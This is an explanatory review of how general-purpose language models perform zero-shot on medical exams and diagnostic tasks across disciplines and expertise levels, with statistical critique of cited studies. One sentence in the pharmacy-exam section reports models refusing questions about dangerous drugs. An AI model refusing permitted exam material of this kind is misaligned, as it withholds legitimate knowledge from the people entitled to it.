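# How reliable general-purpose language models are on biomedical tasks without special training, and why it varies by discipline and expertise level

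## What zero-shot, reliability and expertise level mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights), and then train it further to follow instructions. A general-purpose model is one trained for use in every field, including medicine, without a focus on any one of them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is an example, and so are the models behind most chatbots. Doctors, students and patients ask these models medical questions. Researchers have tested them on licensing examinations, patient cases, hospital records and biology papers, often without adapting them to the work at all.

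Results vary a good deal between medical fields and levels of expertise. Some of this variation is real, but some arises because studies use terms loosely. "Reliable" can mean correct or consistently correct, and "expertise level" has at least three meanings in this literature.

### How a model produces an answer

This section uses one clinical question as an example. A 70-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and her doctor prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. What should the doctor do about the warfarin? The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding, so a good answer is to choose another antibiotic, or to check her clotting within a few days and adjust the warfarin dose.

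The model receives the question as a string of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out what happens next. From the text so far the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

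probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

Here z_i is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and recomputes the scores for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidate tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Top token | Second | Third | Fourth |
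|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

If the program draws at random from these probabilities at a temperature of 1, it chooses a token other than the most likely one more than a third of the time. A different token early on can also change the rest of the answer. An answer about the warfarin that opens with "Avoid" will probably recommend another antibiotic, and one that opens with "Monitor" will probably recommend blood tests. Both are acceptable, but an answer that opens with "No" may not be.

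Setting the temperature to zero removes this kind of randomness. The program then always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should in principle give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine processes together. This is usually harmless, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. In one of their examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

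Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on twelve hardware set-ups, all at temperature zero. One was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on a short mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation was about 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems, and the variation nearly vanished with higher-precision arithmetic. These were small models doing mathematics and programming, so the amount of variation may not be the same for a large model answering a medical question, but the same mechanism applies.

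According to measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such numerical differences hardly matter for a token whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests, as an inference rather than a finding, that medical answers vary most when the model has two plausible answers, such as two defensible treatments, and least on textbook facts.

People who use a commercial chatbot have very little control over this variation. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, whose engineers attribute most of it to the changing load on a provider's servers, which determines how many requests the machine groups together. Hydari and Iqbal add other causes, including model version changes and background material that the software puts in the prompt before the model receives the question.

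### One question put four ways

Zero-shot and few-shot use differ only in the prompt, and neither changes the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the warfarin question and instructions, such as to answer in two sentences for a hospital pharmacist. A few-shot prompt also contains a few worked examples before the question, such as three other drug interactions with the correct advice written out.

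Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further, in this case on thousands of drug questions with their answers. The user then asks the fine-tuned model about warfarin, perhaps in exactly the same words as the zero-shot prompt. Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the weights unchanged. When the question arrives, software searches a drug reference and adds the entry on warfarin to the prompt.

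"Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples of the task, though a general-purpose model's original training included a great deal of medical text. The term covers several ways of prompting, and the choice affects the score. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tried several methods on the same questions from the US medical licensing examination. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, got 46.0% right with a plain zero-shot prompt and 47.3% when passages from Wikipedia were added. A majority vote over twelve differently built prompts, half of them with such passages, reached 53.1%. Another OpenAI model, Codex, scored 60.2%, just above the pass mark of 60%, but this was not zero-shot: the prompt included five worked examples, and the answer to each question was chosen by a vote over a hundred samples.

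These scores are out of date, since Liévin and colleagues list GPT-4 at 86.1% in 2023. The seven-point gap between InstructGPT's plain prompt and its best voting result still matters for reading other studies, because it arose without any retraining. Two papers can both report how a model does "without special training" and have used quite different methods. Many current chatbots also search the web on their own, so a patient who types a bare question may be using retrieval without knowing it.

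### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, usually in a single run through the test. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. Robustness is how often its answer stays the same when the question is reworded or rearranged without changing the correct answer, for example by using an antibiotic's brand name or reordering the answer options. Reliability requires all three.

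Multiple-choice tests make it easy to tell accuracy from consistency, because each answer is a single letter that can be compared with the correct answer and with the model's earlier answers to the same question. The repetition trials in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) rely on this.

Free-text answers are harder to assess. In February 2023 Hana Haver and colleagues at the University of Maryland School of Medicine asked ChatGPT 25 questions about breast cancer screening, three times each, and three radiologists judged the responses. The University of Maryland's *ChatGPT Could Help Answer Health Questions, Per Study* reports that the radiologists found the responses appropriate for 22 questions. On one question, about scheduling a mammogram around a COVID-19 vaccination, the chatbot gave out-of-date advice. On two others its answers varied significantly between attempts, which the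 researchers could not have seen by asking only once. The vaccination advice is a different kind of failure, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Liévin and colleagues found a failure of robustness in InstructGPT. When it answered directly, it picked options C and D too often and option A too seldom, and the pattern was similar after they shuffled the options. In a model with this bias, moving the correct answer from D to A makes a correct response less likely, even though the medical question is the same.

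### Three things called expertise level

Comparator level is the seniority (junior, intermediate or senior) of the clinicians researchers compare with the model. Question level is the stage of training a question is meant for, from first-year student to specialist. User level is how much the person asking the model knows about the subject.

Suppose a model answers fifty questions like the one about warfarin and does as well as a group of senior pharmacists. Pharmacy students also learn this interaction, so the questions are at student level, and matching senior pharmacists on them doesn't show how the model would handle a problem on which specialists disagree. It also doesn't show how the model would respond to the patient herself. She may type only that she has a bladder infection and wants to know whether the antibiotic is safe, without mentioning the warfarin, because she doesn't know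 it matters.

The user's expertise also affects how safely an answer can be used. Commenting on the Maryland study to Medical Xpress (2023), a researcher named Kumar thought ChatGPT could be a good "assistance device" for doctors, who have the knowledge to put a response in perspective, but advised the average consumer against using it for health information. This was an opinion about the chatbot of early 2023, not a measurement, though it explains why the same answer can be safe for a doctor and risky for a layperson.

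### The survey and its plot

*A Survey for Large Language Models in Biomedicine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to consider discipline and expertise level together. It reviewed 484 publications and based its account of zero-shot use on 137 of them. A journal version (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the same title in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, but the wording and errors discussed below are from the August 2024 text.

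The evidence is mostly about OpenAI's models from 2022 to 2024. Wang and colleagues count 36 studies of GPT-4, 35 of GPT-3.5 and 19 of "ChatGPT", with overlaps. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Some of the material in the zero-shot chapter probably doesn't belong there. One example is a project that used BERT, an older kind of language model, to find papers on drug targets with 99% accuracy, but BERT ordinarily needs training for each task.

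Wang and colleagues present their results on expertise mainly in a violin plot, a chart that draws each set of results as a shape that is wider where more results lie. The three shapes are labelled junior, intermediate and senior. The vertical axis shows "relative performance", which is positive for results better than a baseline and negative for worse ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models generally beat the baseline at all levels, that performance is "most consistent at the intermediate level", and that it varies more at "senior and expert levels". They suggest that models may struggle with complex, specialised tasks that demand advanced expertise.

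All of this may be true, but readers can't check it. Wang and colleagues never define the baseline, which could be a group of clinicians, an older model, a pass mark or chance. In the text, they don't report averages, spread, the number of results per level or the studies behind each shape. The number of results matters especially, because a few small studies will scatter more than a large set even if the models behave identically in both. The conclusion also mentions an expert level that isn't in the plot.

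It is unclear whether the plot shows comparator level or question level. "Junior" and "senior" describe clinicians, which suggests comparator level, but the explanation about complex tasks only makes sense for question level. If the labels refer to comparators, a wide shape at the senior end might reflect differences among senior doctors, or among the tests that researchers set them, as easily as any weakness of the models on hard problems. The word "consistent" can also mislead. In the survey it means that results from studies of different models, disciplines and tasks lie close together, not that a model gives the same answer twice.

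### Three studies, one result

Wang and colleagues support their account of diagnosis with three studies that they describe in some detail, two of them wrongly.

The first is a neurosurgical test by Ward and colleagues, and here the description is roughly right. The researchers gave thirty written scenarios to three attending neurosurgeons (fully qualified specialists), four residents, two physician assistants and two medical students on placement, and asked whether each case was urgent and what the likely diagnosis was. The attendings' consensus served as the answer key. GPT-4 matched it every time, and GPT-3.5 scored 92.59%, which is 25 out of 27, so the scoring seems to have covered 27 scenarios, not thirty. The survey's reference list dates the study to 2022, before GPT-4 existed. More importantly, because the attendings supplied the answers, the test could not show a model doing better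 than them.

Wang and colleagues credit GPT-4 with 100% accuracy in breast cancer triage and diagnosis, in close agreement with senior professionals, but the study they cite contains no such figure. *Evaluation of large language models in breast cancer clinical scenarios*, published by Deng, Wang and colleagues in January 2024, gave nine invented cases to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Five specialists with at least ten years' experience rated the responses for quality, relevance and applicability. GPT-4 had the highest average quality score, at 3.56, against 3.18 for Claude 2 and 2.87 for GPT-3.5. Claude 2 was slightly ahead in assessment and diagnosis, though the difference was not statistically significant. The raters agreed with one another only loosely (a kappa of 0.345, where 1 is perfect agreement). No clinician answered the cases, so the study did not compare the models'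 answers with those of senior professionals.

In the third description, Wang and colleagues report that Haver and colleagues showed GPT-4 diagnosing and triaging neurosurgical cases with 100% accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. The cited paper is the Maryland study of breast cancer screening questions, as its title in the survey's reference list shows. It did not involve neurosurgery and could not have used GPT-4, which OpenAI released the month after the researchers asked their questions.

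The most likely explanation is that somebody mixed up notes and recorded the neurosurgical result under three names. We can't tell whether the same mix-up affected the violin plot without the list of studies behind it. If the plot does show comparator level, neither breast cancer study could have contributed a point, because no clinician in either study answered the questions that the models did.

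## Examination questions: accuracy by discipline and by level of exam

Multiple-choice examinations are the easiest way to check claims like the survey's. Every question has an agreed answer and every test has a known length, so a reader can often calculate the number of correct answers from a percentage and see how much evidence supports it.

### Forty-one studies pooled

*The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple-choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) combined 207 scores from 41 studies that tested language models on the sciences medical students learn before they start treating patients. The studies covered anatomy, biochemistry, microbiology and immunology, pathology, pharmacology, physiology, and the first step of the US licensing examination, which draws on all of these.

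Cheverko and colleagues included only commercial models that nobody had fine-tuned or coached for the test, zero-shot prompts (or prompts they inferred to be zero-shot), and questions in English, nearly all without images. If a study had repeated its test, they used the first run, so the results measure accuracy but not consistency. They searched for papers up to August 2025. The newest OpenAI model they included is o1, an early reasoning model, and newer models have since replaced the whole pool.

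To pool the scores, Cheverko and colleagues converted each one to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. They averaged these values, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and converted the average back to a percentage. They used a random-effects model, which means they assumed that true accuracy differs from study to study. This is sensible when every study uses its own questions.

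| OpenAI models | Pooled accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 54.2–64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.4–85.0% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90.1% | 88.0–91.9% |

The newest group was about one and a half times as likely as GPT-3.5 to answer correctly. The paper describes it as more than six times as likely, which is impossible because six times GPT-3.5's 59% is more than 100%. The paper's figure of 6.36 is an odds ratio. GPT-3.5 gave about 1.46 right answers for every wrong one, and multiplying that by 6.36 gives 9.3, or about 90% correct.

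Among OpenAI's models, the version accounted for 54.9% of the variance in scores (56% in the abstract). Cheverko and colleagues also tested the type of question, whether it included a patient's story, where the questions came from, and how easily a web search could find them. None of these explained more than 3%. The analysis didn't include discipline and left nearly half of the variance unexplained, so it doesn't show that discipline is unimportant. But anyone comparing two fields should first check which models the researchers used, because moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added about 23 percentage points, roughly twice the largest gap between disciplines in the same paper.

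Fewer studies tested other companies' models. Claude 3 to 3.7 scored 86.2%, DeepSeek's R1 86.0% and Google's Gemini series 75.5%. Microsoft's Copilot scored lowest at 69.4%, but its interval ran from 54% to 81%.

### Pathology and anatomy

To compare disciplines, Cheverko and colleagues combined the results for GPT-4 and its successors up to o1, because too few studies were available to analyze each model separately. Five of the six disciplines had pooled accuracies between 83% and 87%, with anatomy at 87%. Pathology was lower, at 75%.

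The difference between pathology and the rest was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Pathology was the lowest of six results, and the lowest of six will often look unusual by chance. The merged group also mixes models whose pooled accuracies were 82% and 90%. If the nine pathology studies relied more on plain GPT-4 than the other studies did, differences between the models would explain some of the gap.

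Accuracy also varies widely within each discipline. Cheverko and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4 scored from 57% to 81% in pathology, from 62% to 100% in gross anatomy, and from 50% to 92% in physiology. A single study of one subject is therefore weak evidence of how that subject compares with another.

The paper reports conflicting anatomy results for the older models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In two places it gives their pooled accuracy as 83%, which would mean that the later models improved by only four points, but elsewhere it puts the older models at 65% or below in every discipline. The lower figure is much more plausible, because these models averaged 59% overall and the gross anatomy studies that the paper cites for GPT-3.5 range from 42% to 80%. The 83% is therefore not reliable evidence that anatomy was already easy for GPT-3.5.

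### Eighteen anatomy questions

A single large test avoids some of these problems, because every model answers the same questions under the same conditions. *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) contains 32,603 French questions in 41 medical subjects, drawn from material that students use to prepare for their sixth-year national examination. Some questions have one correct option, some have several, and some ask for a short written answer. Bazoge tested 14 models on them zero-shot.

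On the single-answer questions, OpenAI's o3 came first with 73.2%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 67.0% and GPT-4o at 61.0%. These scores are well below the pooled 90%, but Bazoge made the test hard on purpose. Three small models attempted every multiple-choice question, and Bazoge removed from the test set any question that at least one of them got right. A medical expert also checked 150 questions from the three test sets and approved 124. Of the rest, nine had wrong answers, seven were out of date, four lacked necessary context, and six were outside the expert's field. Even a perfect model would therefore lose marks, because some of the answer keys are wrong. The filtering probably increased the share of such questions, since a small model that answers one correctly is marked wrong and the question stays in the test set.

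Bazoge lists anatomy among the models' best subjects. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.89% in it and o3 scored 77.78%. Every anatomy score is a multiple of one eighteenth, which means the test had 18 anatomy questions, of which DeepSeek-R1 got 16 right and o3 got 14.

How much can 18 questions reveal? Suppose that they are a random sample of all the anatomy questions that an examiner might set. A 95% interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates it as

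[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share correct, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For 16 out of 18, p is 0.889. The middle of the interval comes to 0.82 and the distance to either end is 0.15, so DeepSeek-R1's true accuracy in anatomy could be anything from about 67% to 97%. It might be no better at anatomy than at medicine in general.

Cheverko and colleagues' pool has the same problem as MediQAl, since its median test had only 31 questions. On a test of that length, a score of 25 (81%) has an interval from 64% to 91%, which includes every discipline's pooled figure for the newer models.

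The same calculation works for MediQAl's other subjects. These are some of o3's results on single-answer questions, with counts calculated from the percentages.

| Subject | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 64 of 72 | 89% | 80–94% |
| Cardiology | 257 of 327 | 79% | 74–83% |
| Anatomy | 14 of 18 | 78% | 55–91% |
| Pharmacology | 39 of 54 | 72% | 59–82% |
| Pathology | 52 of 78 | 67% | 56–76% |
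| Liver and digestive disease | 178 of 278 | 64% | 58–69% |
| Psychiatry | 85 of 142 | 60% | 52–68% |
| Epidemiology | 52 of 97 | 54% | 44–63% |

The 35-point gap between genetics and epidemiology is far too large to be due to chance, and so is the 15-point gap between cardiology and digestive disease. The gaps between anatomy, pharmacology and pathology could be due to chance.

MediQAl reports single-answer results for 32 subjects. Two rows, ophthalmology and occupational medicine, are identical for every model, apparently through a copying error, which leaves 30. In 11 of these, o3's interval excludes its overall score of 73.2%. Chance alone would produce one or two such cases, so o3's accuracy does vary by subject. But after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the 30 comparisons, only epidemiology, psychiatry and digestive disease still differ from the overall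 score, all below it. For most subjects, there is no good evidence that o3 did better or worse than it did overall.

In all three question formats, o3 scored below its average on digestive disease and psychiatry. Its endocrinology results were less consistent. They were about average on single-answer questions but second-worst of thirty subjects on written answers. In pathology, o3 scored below average in both multiple-choice formats. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, but both are in the same direction as Cheverko and colleagues' result. Pathology is probably somewhat harder for these models, but the evidence is weaker than a single figure of 75% suggests.

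Bazoge also used Kendall's W to measure how much the models agreed on which subjects were hard. W is 0 when there is no agreement between rankings and 1 when the rankings are identical. It was 0.31 for single-answer questions and 0.51 for written ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that different models will be weak in the same subjects, at least on multiple-choice tests.

The kind of thinking that written questions require may explain part of the agreement on them. Bazoge used GPT-4o to label each question as mainly understanding or mainly reasoning, and a manual check of 858 labels found 8.4% clearly wrong. Averaged over all models and formats, scores were about five points lower on reasoning questions. Subjects with a larger share of reasoning questions had markedly lower scores on written answers (a correlation of −0.70), but there was practically no such relationship on single-answer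 questions.

### From textbook knowledge to practice

*Evaluation of large language models in rheumatology and clinical immunology* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison within one field, rheumatology, which treats arthritis and autoimmune disease. The researchers gave 11 models 2,829 single-choice questions in Chinese, zero-shot. They bought the questions from online vendors, who wrote them to imitate the Chinese national qualification examination. The questions covered four domains, from basic medical science to professional practice, where the model had to interpret test results or choose a treatment. Five of the models show the range of patterns.

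| Model | Basic science (517 questions) | Related specialties (1,698) | Immunology (570) | Practice (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% | 92.6% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | 92.8% | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.5% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 86.8% | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemma3-27B | 69.4% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.5% |

Wang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that models recall facts well but struggle with complex clinical reasoning. The table only partly supports this. DeepSeek-R1 scored five points lower in immunology than in basic science, a gap too large to be due to chance, given more than 500 questions in each. However, Gemma3-27B, a much smaller model from Google, did better in immunology than in basic science, so specialised knowledge isn't harder for every model.

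The practice domain has only 44 questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 36 correctly (82%, with an interval from 68% to 90%), compared with about 40 expected from its overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 37 correctly, compared with 38 expected, so its supposed weakness in practice is a difference of one question.

All 11 models did worse on the 44 questions about practice than on the test as a whole. Their agreement is limited evidence, because they all answered the same questions and three or four ambiguous ones could lower every score. Lower accuracy on practice questions is plausible and fits the lower scores on reasoning questions in MediQAl, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

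### Student, licensing and specialist questions

GPT-4 offers the best comparison of question levels because researchers tested it at all of them. Its accuracy was almost the same on student and licensing questions, but several points lower on specialist questions. It averaged 82% on the student questions in basic science that Cheverko and colleagues pooled. In earlier meta-analyses that they cite, it scored 80% to 82% on licensing examinations and 73% to 77% on questions from medical specialties and dentistry.

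Results on Chinese examinations follow a less clear pattern. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 51 results from 14 studies. GPT-4o scored between 84% and 92% on three years of the licensing examination, and 79% on 1,128 specialist questions in radiation oncology. GPT-4 scored 73.5% on 600 critical care questions, about the same as on most of the complete licensing examinations. It failed in ultrasound medicine, answering 58 of 100 questions correctly.

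These figures come from different studies, and the choice of questions can matter as much as their level. Five of the studies tested GPT-4 on Chinese questions from the 2022 licensing examination. On the full paper of 600 questions, it scored 72.7% in one study and 73.7% in another. In the other three, it scored 69.2% on a selection of 494 questions, 81.3% on a random sample of 160, and 84% on a hand-picked set of 100. The drop between licensing and specialist questions is smaller than this 15-point range, so comparing two separate studies is not enough to establish it.

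Middle-level exams have become much less informative because newer models score close to the maximum. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from two years of the Japanese medical licensing examination, prompting them to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%, with no statistically significant difference between any two. Gemini's accuracy was 98.4% on easy questions and 93.2% on difficult ones. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) reported a similar result on Spanish examinations for entry to specialty training, with a best overall score of 94.8%.

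Accuracy on pharmacy exams has risen just as quickly. Zong and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 failed five successive years of the Chinese pharmacist licensing examination, scoring between 44% and 56%. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) describes a test of four models from June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on all 345 questions of a Japanese pharmacist examination. As the title indicates, the models came close to full marks. Refusals counted as wrong answers, which is another reason scores may differ between disciplines. A model that could answer a question about a dangerous drug may refuse to, and its score would then understate its knowledge of pharmacology.

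Undergraduate questions are not always the easiest for language models. *Enhancing medical education with AI* tested seven models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude, on 120 undergraduate radiology questions. The models averaged 79.9%, well below the Japanese licensing scores. Half of the questions included an image, and the models averaged 64.5% on these, compared with 95.2% on the text questions for the same students.

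Scores on retinal imaging questions were similar. *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* used 226 questions drawn from 78 cases, about two-thirds of them with images. ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking scored highest at 77.4%, and DeepSeek V4 scored lowest at 59.3%. The study ran each model three times and scored the majority answer, so these results are not quite comparable with those from single runs. Because several questions came from each case, the reported interval for the best model (72% to 82%) is a little too narrow.

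| Test | Questions | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate radiology, text only | 60 | Claude | 98.3% |
| Undergraduate radiology, with images | 60 | Claude | 75.0% |
| Japanese medical licensing | 793 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% |
| Chinese rheumatology qualification | 2,829 | DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% |
| Retinal cases, mostly with images | 226 | ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking | 77.4% |

The models differ from row to row, so the table can't give an exact ranking. Still, models scored far higher on specialist text questions in rheumatology than on undergraduate questions with X-rays and scans. Whether a question has an image seems to matter more than the level of the examination, though not for every model and test. In the Japanese examination, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% on questions with images and 97.6% on those without, a difference that was not significant. Perhaps the text of the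 image questions often gave enough information to answer them.

This also affects how to read the survey's claim about senior and expert levels, because specialist tests in image-heavy fields will lower the average for all specialist questions, even if a model handles the written parts well. None of these studies tested question level fairly by keeping the model, subject and format the same and changing only the examinees' stage of training.

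### What an examination leaves out

The Japanese examination separated GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 very well, but the best models now score so high that it is nearly useless for comparing them or finding their weak fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97.2% amounts to about 22 wrong answers out of 793, against about 35 for Grok-4. Spread over twenty specialties, 22 errors would be roughly one each, and one error can't show that a model is weak in a specialty such as dermatology. Some of those errors may also be faults in the answer key, as MediQAl's expert check suggests.

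Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. Bazoge took MediQAl's multiple-choice questions from a public revision website, and Zong and colleagues warn that many Chinese examination questions are probably online. A model trained on those pages could reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Cheverko and colleagues found that scores had little to do with how easily a web search could find the questions, which is weak evidence against memorisation. But they had to infer how easy the questions were to find from each paper's description, and a question can enter training data without being easy to search for. Newly written questions provide a better check. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* uses both published questions and new ones by experts, so a drop on the new set would point to memorisation. This check is useful in genetics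 because o3's high score there in MediQAl could reflect either the orderly rules of inheritance or familiar examination questions.

Even a new exam question gives the model more help than a patient would, because the examiner has already decided which facts matter. An exam version of the earlier warfarin case would mention the warfarin and include only one correct option. Choosing that option doesn't show that the model would ask about the woman's other medicines, or that it could explain the choice between two acceptable plans.

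Treating a patient also involves a series of decisions, so *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* objects to the usual scoring, which counts each question separately even when several belong to one case. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, each case has five questions, and errors are independent, the model will get every step right in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Errors probably cluster, because a wrong diagnosis tends to lead to a wrong answer about treatment, so the true figure would lie between 59% and 90%.

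## Comparisons with junior, intermediate and senior clinicians

Researchers can only tell whether a model does better than the doctors who would otherwise do the work by giving both the same cases. An examination score can't show this, and few studies have made the comparison. The survey's claim about junior, intermediate and senior levels rests on such studies, if its plot does show the seniority of the clinicians compared with the models.

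### Seventeen studies with doctors in them

For the early models, the best summary is *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 83 studies from June 2018 to June 2024 in which a model had to make a diagnosis. The pooled accuracy was 52.1%, with an interval from 47.0% to 57.1%. That is far below the examination scores, but in 73 of the studies the model had to give its diagnosis in free text, with no options to choose from. The figure is also out of date, since GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 40.

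Only 17 of the 83 studies compared models with physicians. Takita and colleagues classed trainees and residents as non-experts and all physicians past that stage as experts.

| Comparator | Physicians' lead over the models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

The experts' lead over these models is statistically significant. The claim that the models matched residents is less well supported, because the interval allows for residents being 15 points better or 15 points worse. The experts' lead over the models may also be no larger than the residents' lead. The difference between the two leads is 15.2 points, with an interval from about −4 to 34 if the two estimates are treated as independent.

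Most of the comparison between experts and non-experts comes from different studies with different patients. Of the 17 studies, eight recruited only experts and six recruited only non-experts. Only three, all in radiology, tested both groups on the same cases (32, 106 and 150 of them). Takita and colleagues adjusted for specialty, type of task and several other features, but not for how hard the cases were.

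They rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small and nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. Excluding those studies changed the results little. A check also suggested publication bias, so some studies with unwelcome results may never have been published.

Accuracy differed significantly from general medicine in only two specialties, urology and dermatology. The urology result comes from a single study, which tested GPT-3.5 on 306 cases. Takita and colleagues suggest that dermatology suits AI because it is visual and AI is good at recognising patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the four dermatology studies tested only GPT-3.5, which can't take images. The lack of a significant difference in other specialties is also weak evidence that accuracy there is similar. Nine specialties, including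 urology, had one study each, and a single study would have to be very large or have a very unusual result to show a significant difference.

*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies that compared models with clinicians. The studies covered 4,762 cases and at least 193 clinicians, from residents to specialists with more than 30 years' experience. About half of the studies are also in Takita and colleagues' review, so this one is only partly new evidence. The accuracy of each study's best model on the main diagnosis ranged from 25% to 97.8%, so an average would mean very little.

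Shan and colleagues rated 20 of the 30 studies at high risk of bias, chiefly because the diagnoses were already known. They report that clinicians were more accurate than the models in 20 of the 30 studies, but give this as 33.7% instead of 66.7%. The count is probably correct, because they list the other 10 studies as ones in which the models did better. They conclude that the models still fell short of clinicians.

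### Nine models and nine radiologists

Neither review has an intermediate group, but Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) included one in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support*. They wrote 50 yes-or-no questions from breast cancer guidelines and gave them to three residents (one to five years' experience after licensing), three fellows (five to ten years) and three attendings (more than ten years). Nine models from 2024 answered each question three times, with no background material in the prompt. Each row below therefore covers 150 answers, from either three doctors or three runs of one model. The counts are calculated from the average scores.

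| Who answered | Correct out of 150 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 146 | 97% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 139 | 93% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 92% |
| Attendings | 132 | 88% |
| Residents | 132 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 129 | 86% |
| Fellows | 122 | 81% |
| Ernie Bot 3.5 | 100 | 67% |

ChatGPT-4o did significantly better than all three groups, including the attendings (p = 0.03), though this result is not in the abstract. Four other models did significantly better than only the fellows. The doctors had 30 minutes for 50 questions and could not look anything up, which made the test hard because they would normally have the guidelines at hand.

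The fellows, the middle group, scored lowest. They were weaker only on the radiology questions, where they got 68% right, against 82% for the attendings and 83% for the residents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the residents had studied the guidelines more recently. The gap could also be due to chance, since none of the differences between groups of doctors was significant. Ten answers separate the fellows from the other two groups, and one fellow's poor performance could account for all ten.

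In this study, the nine models range from 9 points ahead of the attendings to 21 points behind, and from 16 points ahead of the fellows to 15 behind. Both ranges are about 31 points wide because each comparison subtracts one fixed number from the same nine scores. So when everyone answers the same questions, a set of models can't be "steadier at one level" of clinician than at another. The scatter can differ only when results from different tests or different groups of doctors are combined, as in the survey's violin plot.

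### Reasoning models in the emergency department

The models in those studies are old. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested two somewhat newer ones, o1-preview and o1, reasoning models from late 2024. In their most realistic experiment, they took the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston and cut each record off at three points: triage, the first assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians listed the likely diagnoses. Two other attendings scored the lists without being told who had written them, and they could almost never tell. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

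| Stage | o1 | First attending | Second attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model did better than both attendings at every stage, and the differences were significant at the first two. The records were real and untidy, so this result contrasts with a study cited by Takita and colleagues, in which models did much worse than physicians when working from detailed hospital records. That study used Llama 2 and other open models of its generation.

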